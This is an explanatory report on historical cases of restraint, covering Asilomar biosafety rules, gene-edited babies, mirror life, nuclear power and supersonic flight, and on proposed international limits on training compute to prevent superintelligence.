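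Those guidelines called the physical levels P1 to P4. P1 was an ordinary laboratory, while P4 required protective equipment such as full-body suits, according to the National Library of Medicine. The guidelines also graded the bacteria. EK1 was the usual laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12. EK2 was a deliberately disabled strain, and EK3 was a disabled strain that had also passed tests in animals. Scientists could trade one kind of protection for the other. For example, copying random fragments of monkey DNA required either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria.

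### A bacterium that could not survive outside

When the guidelines' authors began work, no EK2 strain existed. Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reports that Curtiss had proposed one at Asilomar and volunteered to build it. He called it χ1776, for the bicentenary of American independence, and gave it several separate weaknesses:

- It could not make diaminopimelic acid, which *E. coli* needs for its cell wall and cannot get from human tissue. A cell that tries to grow without it bursts.
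- It could not make thymine, one of the four "letters" of DNA, so outside the laboratory it could not copy its genes and soon died.
- Bile salts, which help people digest fat, killed it in the gut.

The work took Curtiss about a year, longer than he had hoped. An early version survived without diaminopimelic acid because the cells produced a slimy coat that held them together, so he had to disable the coat too.

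Curtiss needed several defects because a mutation can undo a single one. Roughly one cell in ten million to one in a billion would regain its resistance to bile salts. Suppose a ten-litre tank contains 10¹³ cells, and each has a 10⁻⁷ chance of overcoming any one defect. With a single defect, about 10⁶ cells would overcome it. With two independent defects, the chance for each cell is 10⁻¹⁴, so the expected number of cells that overcome both is 0.1. This calculation holds only if no single mutation can repair both defects. Curtiss's patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, therefore recommends deleting whole genes where possible, or damaging the same function in two places. For an EK2 strain, NIH required that the foreign DNA escape from no more than one cell in 100 million.

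In 1976 NIH approved χ1776, a disabled strain of bacteria, and scientists could start on experiments with mammalian genes that the guidelines allowed only in such strains. Many scientists found χ1776 maddening to grow, but both people who feared an accident and people who wanted to get back to work could accept it. When the biologists stopped their work, they had the advantage of already knowing roughly how to disable a bacterium. People who want to pause AI so that researchers can solve alignment can't count on a solution arriving in a year.

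### Relaxing the rules

NIH soon found that it had made its rules hard to change. Donald Fredrickson, the agency's director at the time, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to turn into a germ that could cause an epidemic. But NIH had not included a procedure for revising the guidelines, and the new version did not take effect until January 1979.

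The public argument had grown much louder by then. Towns held hearings on whether to allow the research, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth asked a court to stop all of it. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills, but none passed. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes this to disagreement among members, some of whom wanted strong penalties while others trusted the scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local governments. Scientists also lobbied hard against the bills.

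Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, describes how NIH then relaxed its rules. About 80 per cent of the research used K-12. In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for many of these experiments, and in July 1981 it exempted work with K-12 from the guidelines. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and his colleague Allan Campbell proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. The advisory committee refused, voting 17 to 3 in February 1982 to keep them compulsory for institutions that received NIH money. Curtiss had changed his mind too, and came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless, according to the National Library of Medicine.

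Compliance was good but not perfect. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with certified DNA. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines, but most did.

The epidemics that people feared in 1974 never happened. Fredrickson argues that it would be unfair to judge Asilomar by this outcome, because the scientists could not have known it, and the experiments that could have told them were the ones they feared most. That seems right, but the outcome still makes Asilomar a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears. The biologists gave up a small part of their work for a short time, and as they learned more, the evidence favoured letting them continue, so we don't know whether they would have stopped for decades if the danger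 had proved real.

### What Asilomar left out

Berg chose the guests himself, and most were molecular biologists. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public could take part in the decision. The group did not think molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

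The historian Charles Weiner complained that Asilomar focused "on the means, not the ends", dealing with the safety of the new tools and excluding human genetic modification and deliberate misuse. GMWatch (2025), a campaign site critical of genetic engineering, quotes him with approval. The conference statement is almost entirely about containment, which supports his description.

Leaving military uses off the Asilomar agenda looks worse now than it did then. Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* reports the view of Matthew Cobb, a zoologist and historian, that recombinant DNA could have contributed to biological weapons and that the organisers avoided the subject deliberately. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was secretly expanding its germ-weapons programme. In 1982 the NIH committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for such weapons, because it thought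 the 1972 convention already covered them.

Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method a few months before the meeting. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025) recounts that one of the organisers found out and kept quiet, fearing that people would see the conference as a way to lift the moratorium and start making money. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, writes of a "dark side" to the meeting. The patent eventually earned the two universities that owned it more than $250 million. Most people who voted to resume the research had no share in the patent and did not know about it when they voted.

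### The first gene-edited babies

Human genetic modification, which Asilomar set aside, became a practical question some forty years later. Doctors can now edit the genes in a patient's own cells without the patient's children inheriting the change. Heritable editing alters an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting person can pass the change on. In 2015 an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to attempt heritable editing before researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. The Future of Life Institute set very similar conditions for superintelligence ten years later.

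In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). He used CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen point. A third edited child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, not least because doctors had safer ways to protect the children from infection, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by the law professor Henry Greely, reports that He Jiankui is now doing gene-editing research again, without government support.

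The norm failed to stop him because he needed little more than an inexpensive method and help from people who worked in fertility treatment. Several American scientists knew of his plan and did not make it public. The punishment has probably deterred others, though. The authorities could impose it because he announced the births himself, since he, like the biologists of 1974, could claim credit for his work only by making it public.

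In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. They wanted countries to agree not to permit pregnancies with edited embryos "unless certain conditions are met", according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*. NIH director Francis Collins supported them. Other scientists preferred to write strict conditions for a first clinical trial. No global agreement followed.

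In May 2025, three organisations that represent the gene- and cell-therapy field renewed the call for a moratorium on editing the human germline, this time for ten years. The International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) cited the lack of evidence that editing was safe, the few cases in which anyone would need it, and the lack of ethical agreement. The three organisations also have an interest in preventing another scandal over gene-edited babies, because it could damage companies that treat existing patients. The call has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*).

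### Does the norm still hold?

By November 2025 the same organisations felt they had to restate their position. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) attributes this to "commercial efforts to normalize" the practice. Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New York startup in the field, is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes in cells, and that its founder, Cathy Tie, hopes to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks.

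The science is moving in the company's direction. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* describes how researchers in Kathy Niakan's laboratory at the University of Cambridge have been using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reports on editing embryos at the single-cell stage, which gives the best chance of changing every cell in the body. But base editing in embryos "fixes some mutations and creates others", according to a Chemical & Engineering News headline that ISCT reproduced in June 2026.

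In late 2026 the norm still holds on the most important point, as nobody has publicly announced another gene-edited birth since He's three. Flinn (2025), in *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*, notes that the United States, countries across Europe and much of the rest of the world ban the practice. The American ban depends on a clause in the yearly budget that forbids the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications, so it would lapse if Congress failed to renew the clause.

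The agreement that nobody should even work towards gene-edited babies has weakened. He Jiankui hid his project until the babies were born in 2018, whereas Tie gives interviews about hers.

Patients can also travel to avoid a ban. American law prohibits "three-person IVF", which combines the parents' DNA with a small amount from a second woman's egg. Girls born this way can pass the second woman's DNA on to their own children. Emma McDonald Kennedy, writing in November 2026 about an investigation by the news outlet STAT, says that clinics in countries without regulation now offer the procedure routinely. If embryo editing becomes reliable, clinics in the same countries could sell it to parents who have good reason to keep it private.

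### Mirror life

Researchers who worry about mirror life are trying to act much earlier. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. Chemists can make some of the opposite versions. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that these could lead to better medicines. The body's enzymes don't fit mirror molecules well, so a mirror drug may break down more slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of mirror molecules.

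In December 2024, 38 researchers argued in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror cell (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, 2024). The group included two Nobel laureates and several people who had been working towards making one. Two of the 38, writing for Think Global Health, put the technology 10 to 30 years away. Kate Adamala, who had worked on it herself, said no unlikely breakthrough was necessary: "I can draw you a list of things that need to happen" (quoted in Scientific American, *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*).

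Their argument starts from the fact that living things recognise one another by molecular shape. To detect many infections, the human immune system must cut up a germ's proteins and display the pieces, but its enzymes would have difficulty cutting mirror proteins. Animals and plants have similar weaknesses. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and most antibiotics would not work on them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble digesting much ordinary food, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, are identical to their mirror images. A strain that could live on these might spread through soil, water and many species, with little to stop it.

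Each step is plausible, but nobody can test the whole argument without building the organism. The Asilomar scientists faced the same problem, and their fears turned out to be exaggerated. But underestimating the danger of mirror life might be a mistake that is impossible to reverse. Researchers can check parts of the argument safely, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, which can't reproduce.

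The authors advised funders not to support the creation of mirror bacteria, while leaving research on mirror molecules free to continue. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*, a notice on the website Astrobiology, lists follow-up meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025. Binding rules have been slower to come. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reported in June that scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. Ireland wrote a month later that prevention was "proving to be more difficult than you might think".

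One difficulty is deciding which research to ban. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would let drug companies make mirror proteins much more cheaply. But it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build, so allowing it would leave much less work for anyone who later ignored a ban on mirror bacteria. In 2022 Chinese researchers built a mirror enzyme that could produce the RNA such a ribosome needs.

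Checking compliance may become easier. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror organisms. A detector could warn of an escape, but it would be less useful for catching a laboratory that kept its work contained.

So far, mirror life shows that scientists can give up a project they had wanted to pursue, before anyone has built a company around it. Collingridge thought societies usually know too little to act this early. But nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet, so nobody has had to resist building one. Restraint will be harder when a laboratory is a year or two from success and thinks a rival might get there first.

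### Why scientists could stop, and when they might not

In 1974 only a few laboratories had mastered recombinant DNA techniques, so Berg could invite most of the leading researchers to one conference centre. Heritable editing quickly became harder to coordinate, because CRISPR spread to thousands of laboratories and fertility clinics operate in most countries. Mirror biology is still a small field because few groups can build long mirror molecules, though their number will grow as chemical synthesis gets cheaper.

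NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants, and other US agencies adopted the same rules for the work they funded. But agencies have this power only over research they pay for. Since 1996 Congress has forbidden federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, so companies that edit embryos have no federal grant to lose. The ban was meant to discourage the work, but it has left private investors to fund it and reduced the government's influence over how companies do it.

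Professional norms work best on people who need their colleagues' approval. A scientist who breaks a moratorium may lose collaborators, access to journals and a career. Norms have less influence on a clinic, which depends more on paying customers than on citations, and those customers may prefer that its work go unpublished.

Profit was also some way off in 1974, so biologists who delayed their work for months risked little except that others would make the discoveries first. The first genetically engineered insulin did not reach patients until 1982. By 1977, when Congress was considering its bills, the first biotechnology companies already existed and scientists could describe the medicines a strict law might delay. Berg would have had a much harder time getting a moratorium if he had waited until then to ask for one. The Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause in 2023, when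 they were already selling their products.

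## Nuclear power and supersonic flight: useful technologies held back for decades

Unlike the experiments that biologists paused in 1974, whose results nobody was selling yet, nuclear power was already a large business when opposition to it grew. Several governments were paying for supersonic airliners because they expected them to dominate long-distance travel. Both technologies then fell far short of those expectations for decades, so they test the claim that nobody can stop a profitable technology. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) is part of a series of case studies by AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded. In the series, the group looks for cases where someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them.

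### The American stall

American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973. By 1978 they had ordered about 250 in all, but they later cancelled roughly half, including every reactor ordered after 1973. Since 1978, builders have started and finished only two reactors, both begun in 2013 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The older reactors still produce about a fifth of the country's electricity.

Orders for new reactors collapsed several years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which people often treat as the start of the stall. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had planned for, and high interest rates made large projects expensive to finance. According to AI Impacts, reactors begun in the late 1970s also took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

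Protesters stopped some plants, including one at Bodega Bay near San Francisco in the early 1960s, but they never won a national ban. Their influence on regulation probably mattered more. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes an alliance between the utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and the congressional committee that oversaw the commission. In the 1970s new campaign groups and ambitious politicians broke up this alliance and forced the government to regulate reactors more strictly.

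### Germany, France and South Korea

In Germany the opponents won outright. Local people resisted a plant at Wyhl in the 1970s, and their movement helped create the Green Party. The Greens entered the national government in 1998 and agreed a slow phase-out with their coalition partner. Angela Merkel's government reversed that policy in 2010. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. After huge protests, Merkel decided to close every German reactor by 2022. The energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last three closures until 15 April 2023.

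France responded to the oil crisis by building reactors, under a plan the government announced without public or parliamentary debate. It still gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from them, but its newest reactor, at Flamanville, was years late and far over budget. South Korea has controlled costs better. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) reports that the country consistently builds its standard reactor in five to six years. Nuclear growth there still stalled for a time after Fukushima and a 2013 scandal over counterfeit parts.

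### Why reactors became expensive

AI Impacts mainly blames regulation for the stall in American nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes when a plant was half built, so builders had to redo finished work. AI Impacts is unsure whether activists planned this or the commission had no incentive to care whether anyone built reactors.

Cost studies support part of that explanation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) analysed 107 American plants and found that the cost of a new one more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. In most industries, people expect costs to fall as builders gain experience. For three of the four standard designs the study examined, the first plant was the cheapest.

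They then divided the cost of one design into 61 accounts to see why it rose between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase. Engineers who compiled the data at the time blamed new safety rules, but also managers' reactions to them, designs that were not ready when construction began, and low morale. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that increase.

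Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, tried to estimate how much each party contributed to the overruns. They compared a well-run plant of 1987, which cost about $1.5 billion before interest and took six years, with a typical one that cost $2.5 billion and took just over eight. In their model, rework caused 47.7 per cent of the cost difference, including interest, and the regulator caused 36.1 per cent of the rework. Multiplying these attributes about 17 per cent of the overrun to the regulator. This result assumes that the regulator was to blame whenever construction started with an unfinished design. The comparison also leaves out the cost of any rule that applied to both plants, so the full effect of regulation could be much larger.

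Some of the increase in nuclear plant costs came before mass protests or a famous accident. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites an early government report that estimated a rise of 15 to 20 per cent in the year to March 1968. Labour and materials accounted for about six percentage points, and the other causes included higher borrowing costs and changing interpretations of the safety requirements.

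Pielke argues in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the American cost increase was a policy choice, because several other countries avoided it. South Korea is good evidence that reactors need not cost so much. But it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to safety rules, because a state-controlled utility there repeatedly built similar plants with the same suppliers. Eash-Gates and colleagues also warn that independently checked cost figures from Asia are scarce.

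Nuclear power's high costs were harder to justify because utilities had cheap alternatives. They could burn coal in the 1970s, and by 2020 the investment bank Lazard estimated that power from a new American gas plant cost $44 to $73 per megawatt-hour, compared with $129 to $198 from a new reactor. Competition hurt existing plants too. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985, six years after the accident at the neighboring reactor, and ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money.

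### The revival of 2025 and 2026

Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy that reactor's output for twenty years, so the owner is preparing to restart it. Data centres need power day and night, and the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) calls Silicon Valley firms the newest advocates of nuclear energy. Stargate, a project seeking $500 billion to build AI data centres, plans to use nuclear power.

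The American government has also changed sides. In May 2025 President Trump signed orders to speed up licensing and quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. *The New Nuclear Delivery Model* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, lists federal awards for small reactors and $17.5 billion in federal financing.

Money and faster licences may not be enough to revive nuclear construction. The two Vogtle reactors cost more than twice their original estimate of $14 billion, and in 2017 the owners of a similar project in South Carolina abandoned it after spending $9 billion. The United States also lost much of its skilled workforce during the decades when it built almost no reactors, so the effects of the stall will outlast the policies that helped cause it.

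### The American supersonic airliner

President Kennedy committed the United States to a supersonic transport (SST) in June 1963, just after Pan American took options on six Concordes, the airliner Britain and France were developing together. *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) compares the decision to an arms race. Officials seemed to know the aircraft was premature but saw no way to stay out of the competition. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied Kennedy's market forecasts, had concluded there was "no economic justification" for the programme.

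An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, which people hear as a sonic boom along a strip tens of miles wide. Engineers measure the boom by the sudden rise in air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Kennedy's proposal described 1 psf as a level the public was expected to accept and compared 2.5 psf to thunder at close range. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, averaging 1.3 psf. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73 per cent of residents polled thought they could learn to live with the noise.

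Boeing's first design had wings that swung back at high speed, but the machinery was too heavy. The replacement design weighed 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target, and would have produced sonic booms of 2 pounds per square foot while cruising and 3.5 while accelerating.

William Shurcliff, a physicist in Massachusetts, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it in his evenings and weekends. He addressed newsletters to its roughly 4,000 members with a machine he had built himself. His handbook on the supersonic transport sold more than 100,000 copies. He also sent newspapers maps of the areas where people would hear the booms, and many printed them.

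President Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic transport programme in 1969. One found that the threat from Concorde, the original reason for the programme, was not materialising. The other recommended ending government support. Nixon continued anyway and tried to keep the reports confidential, which moved the dispute to Congress. In March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 against further funding and the Senate followed by 51 to 46, although Nixon had personally lobbied undecided senators (*Senate Defeats SST*). The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971) reports that the Senate voted 58 to 37 in May against reviving the project. The government had already spent nearly a billion dollars on it.

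### Concorde and the ban over land

Britain and France kept developing Concorde. Their spending grew to about five times the first estimate, and Britain came to regret the project, but its 1962 treaty with France had no exit clause. Airlines had once held options on more than a hundred Concordes, but only 14 entered service, all with the two countries' state airlines. A Concorde cost about twice as much to buy and to operate as a Boeing 747 and carried about a quarter as many passengers. British Airways eventually made an operating profit on its New York route, but it had paid far less for its aircraft than they cost to build. The last Concorde flew in 2003.

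In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. It said it wanted to protect people from sonic booms rather than to restrict speed itself, and that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

More than fifty years later, the agency thinks that day has come. President Trump ordered it in June 2025 to repeal the ban, and the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes to allow supersonic flights whose booms do not exceed 0.11 psf at the surface, less than a tenth of the average in Oklahoma City. A pilot can meet the limit by flying high and only slightly faster than sound, because warmer air lower down bends the shock wave back up before it reaches the ground. The proposal would replace a speed limit with a strict noise limit, which Concorde could not have met at its normal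 cruising speed.

The repeal is running late. Trump's deadline was December 2025, but the FAA did not publish its proposal until July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*). The agency plans a second rule on noise at take-off and landing and hopes to finish both by mid-2027 (AVweb's *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight*). The House has passed a bill that would require the FAA to end the ban within a year, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. Until a new rule takes effect, companies need special permission. Hermeus, an aircraft developer, applied in January 2026 to make up to seven supersonic test flights over a missile range in New Mexico (Federal Register (2026)).

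### How restraint drove investors away

Opponents of American reactors won without persuading Congress to outlaw them. They needed only to help make each plant slow and expensive enough that utilities stopped ordering more. Delay is costly even if the design never changes, because the owner pays interest for years before selling any electricity. If a builder borrows evenly over *T* years at an annual interest rate *r*, compounding continuously, the debt at completion for each dollar of construction is

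(e^(*rT*) − 1)/(*rT*).

If a utility borrows at 10 per cent interest, compounded continuously, and spends the money evenly over the construction period, each dollar of construction spending comes to about $1.37 with interest when a nuclear plant takes six years to build and $1.93 when it takes twelve. Doubling the construction time therefore raises the final bill by about 41 per cent, and a utility that fears further delays may choose a coal plant instead.

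Noise was a similar problem for the American SST. In late 1969 the government told Boeing to make the aircraft much quieter, which required heavier engines and wings and made a poor business case worse. By then Boeing did not intend to spend its own money on producing the plane. The later ban on sonic booms over land removed many routes that any supersonic airliner might have flown.

Countries held back both technologies without a world treaty. France could build reactors while Germany closed them, and Germany could buy French electricity when it ran short. The Americans had feared that a foreign supersonic airliner would ruin their aircraft industry, but Concorde sold so badly that they lost almost nothing by dropping out.

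Critics can reply that these technologies were bad investments and that restraint gets too much credit for holding them back. For supersonic flight they are mostly right. American Heritage's *A couple of big mistakes in developing our own SST* argues that cancellation saved the United States from a commercial disaster, and Concorde's poor sales support this. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* also calls Concorde's economics unworkable, but blames the ban on supersonic flight over land for destroying the business case for a successor. Boom wants to sell supersonic airliners, so it has an interest in blaming the ban. An American programme in the 1990s designed an aircraft mainly for ocean routes, where the ban did not apply, and still ended because of noise and cost.

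The objection is much weaker for German nuclear power. The companies had already paid for their reactors, and a finished reactor is fairly cheap to run. In 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation, which would make little sense if the plants had been worthless. Germany gave up profitable reactors because voters and politicians wanted it to. The stall in American nuclear power falls somewhere between the two cases, since regulation and poor management both raised costs while demand weakened.

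Germany is therefore the best support here for Grace, who lists nuclear energy among valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, and concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". But nuclear power and supersonic flight also fit the argument by Barnett and his co-authors that societies give up technologies that have good substitutes. Germany could replace its reactors with other power stations, and travellers could take slower aircraft.

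### The price of holding back

Substitutes can also kill people. AI Impacts estimates what the United States lost by supposing that a fifth of its electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, came from nuclear power instead of coal or gas. It uses death rates from the website Our World in Data, which count accidents and air pollution: 25 deaths per TWh for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear. The number of lives saved each year would be

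800 × (25 − 0.03) ≈ 20,000 if nuclear power replaced coal, and

800 × (3 − 0.03) ≈ 2,400 if it replaced gas.

Most of the nuclear deaths counted in the 0.03 figure came from the evacuation around Fukushima. Japan's government has attributed only one death there to radiation.

To estimate the financial cost of holding back nuclear power, AI Impacts starts with nuclear electricity at $150 per megawatt-hour and assumes that construction makes up 80 per cent of this. South Korean construction prices are about a quarter of American ones. If Americans could build at those prices, the construction cost would fall from $120 to $30 and the total to $60. Using this estimate and another analyst's figures, AI Impacts assumes that nuclear power could be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, which would save $16 billion a year. It values the avoided climate damage at another $20 billion to $30 billion.

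These are rough upper estimates. Coal's share of American electricity fell from 45 per cent in 2010 to 20 per cent in 2022, so new reactors today would often replace gas or renewables. The death rates are averages, and American coal plants with modern filters probably cause fewer deaths. Lighter regulation might not have brought costs down to South Korean levels. Still, coal was the main alternative for most of the stall, and even a tenth of the higher figure would mean 2,000 deaths a year.

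The German estimate is firmer because it concerns plants that closed. The economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data to model how the country's power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. According to AI Impacts, they found that closing about half of Germany's nuclear plants caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The closures also added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage. The benefits from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth about $0.2 billion a year.

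Grace gives a similar example from medicine. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Some advocates of halting AI hope that a frightening incident will move governments to act. The Fukushima accident did lead Germany's government to act within months, and the country closed its reactors while its coal plants were still running.

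## Proposals for a treaty or law against superintelligence

People who fear superintelligence think that one system built anywhere could kill everyone, so they want rules that bind every country. By contrast, Germany could close its reactors without asking France, and the United States lost little by leaving supersonic flight to the Europeans. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the full text of such an agreement, with fifteen articles and a commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They conceded that governments lacked the political will to adopt it. They thought it would work technically if countries adopted it then, but that progress in AI could make it less effective.

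Two proposals from 2026 take different approaches. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario better known as Plan A, the United States and China jointly slow AI development, delaying superintelligence until 2040. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is an American bill with criminal penalties.

### A cap on training

The draft agreement would limit how many arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a model. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to show its code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ operations would apply to further training of existing models, because many of them are free to download and nobody can recall them.

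The cap is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by the middle of that year. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before the model is trained.

The draft would enforce the cap by controlling chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. At half its top speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about two years to reach the cap, while a data centre with 100,000 would need less than three hours. Occasional visits to a large data centre could miss a run that broke the cap, so the draft calls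 for continuous monitoring.

Countries would have 120 days to register their clusters and move them into declared facilities. They would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until someone certified their destruction. Companies would still own their chips and could use them for permitted work, mainly inference (running existing models).

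### Why a cap wears out

Suppose better methods make training *g* times as efficient each year. After *t* years, a training run at a fixed cap of *C* operations achieves as much as

*C* × *g*^*t*

operations would achieve with today's methods. With *g* = 3, the same compute does 27 times as much after three years. To hold capabilities steady, governments would have to lower a cap of 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²². The 16 chips that anyone may own without inspection would also become more dangerous. In three years they could match a present-day run of 10²⁴ operations in 27 days instead of two years.

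If building dangerous AI with today's methods would take *R* times the cap, the cap keeps it out of reach for ln *R*/ln *g* years. The table's last column uses an invented value of 1,000 for *R*.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (*g*) | What the same compute does after three years | Years until the cap allows dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 times as much | 38 |
| 2 | 8 times | 10 |
| 3 | 27 times | 6.3 |
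| 5 | 125 times | 4.3 |

Scher and colleagues use a *g* of 3, from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and others. That study also found that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, so progress can come in sudden jumps. The estimate of 3 predates the acceleration that Amodei attributes to recursive self-improvement, so *g* may be higher now. But a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on working at large scale. If so, a cap on compute would also reduce *g*.

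In the table, cutting *g* from 3 to 1.2 gains about thirty years, so the draft restricts research as well as training. The restricted research includes better ways of training general-purpose models, ways of spreading training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. A technical body would classify each kind as banned or monitored, and members could not fund, teach or publish the banned kinds. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

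To enforce this, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers might be enough to develop a new kind of AI, and that outsiders would struggle to detect such work.

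### Inspection, punishment and exit

A council would run the agreement by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, and other powerful countries might join later. The head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately if it seemed to have become too high, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. If the council deadlocked, the old cap would return even as better methods made it more dangerous.

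Any member that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection, and the suspect would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. Each country could face up to twenty challenge inspections a year. But because approval requires consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues compensate for this with other sources of information. Members would promise not to hide anything from one another's satellites, both powers would run their own intelligence efforts, and whistleblowers and their families could get asylum.

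A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. If it did not stop, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The same would apply to countries that had never joined. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would end the attack, and other members would promise not to treat the attack as aggression. Baruch wanted punishments that no country could veto, and the draft comes close by letting each member act alone.

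The threat of attack is credible against a small country, as the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites showed. It is much less credible between the United States and China, since each could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Their compliance would depend mostly on both still wanting the agreement.

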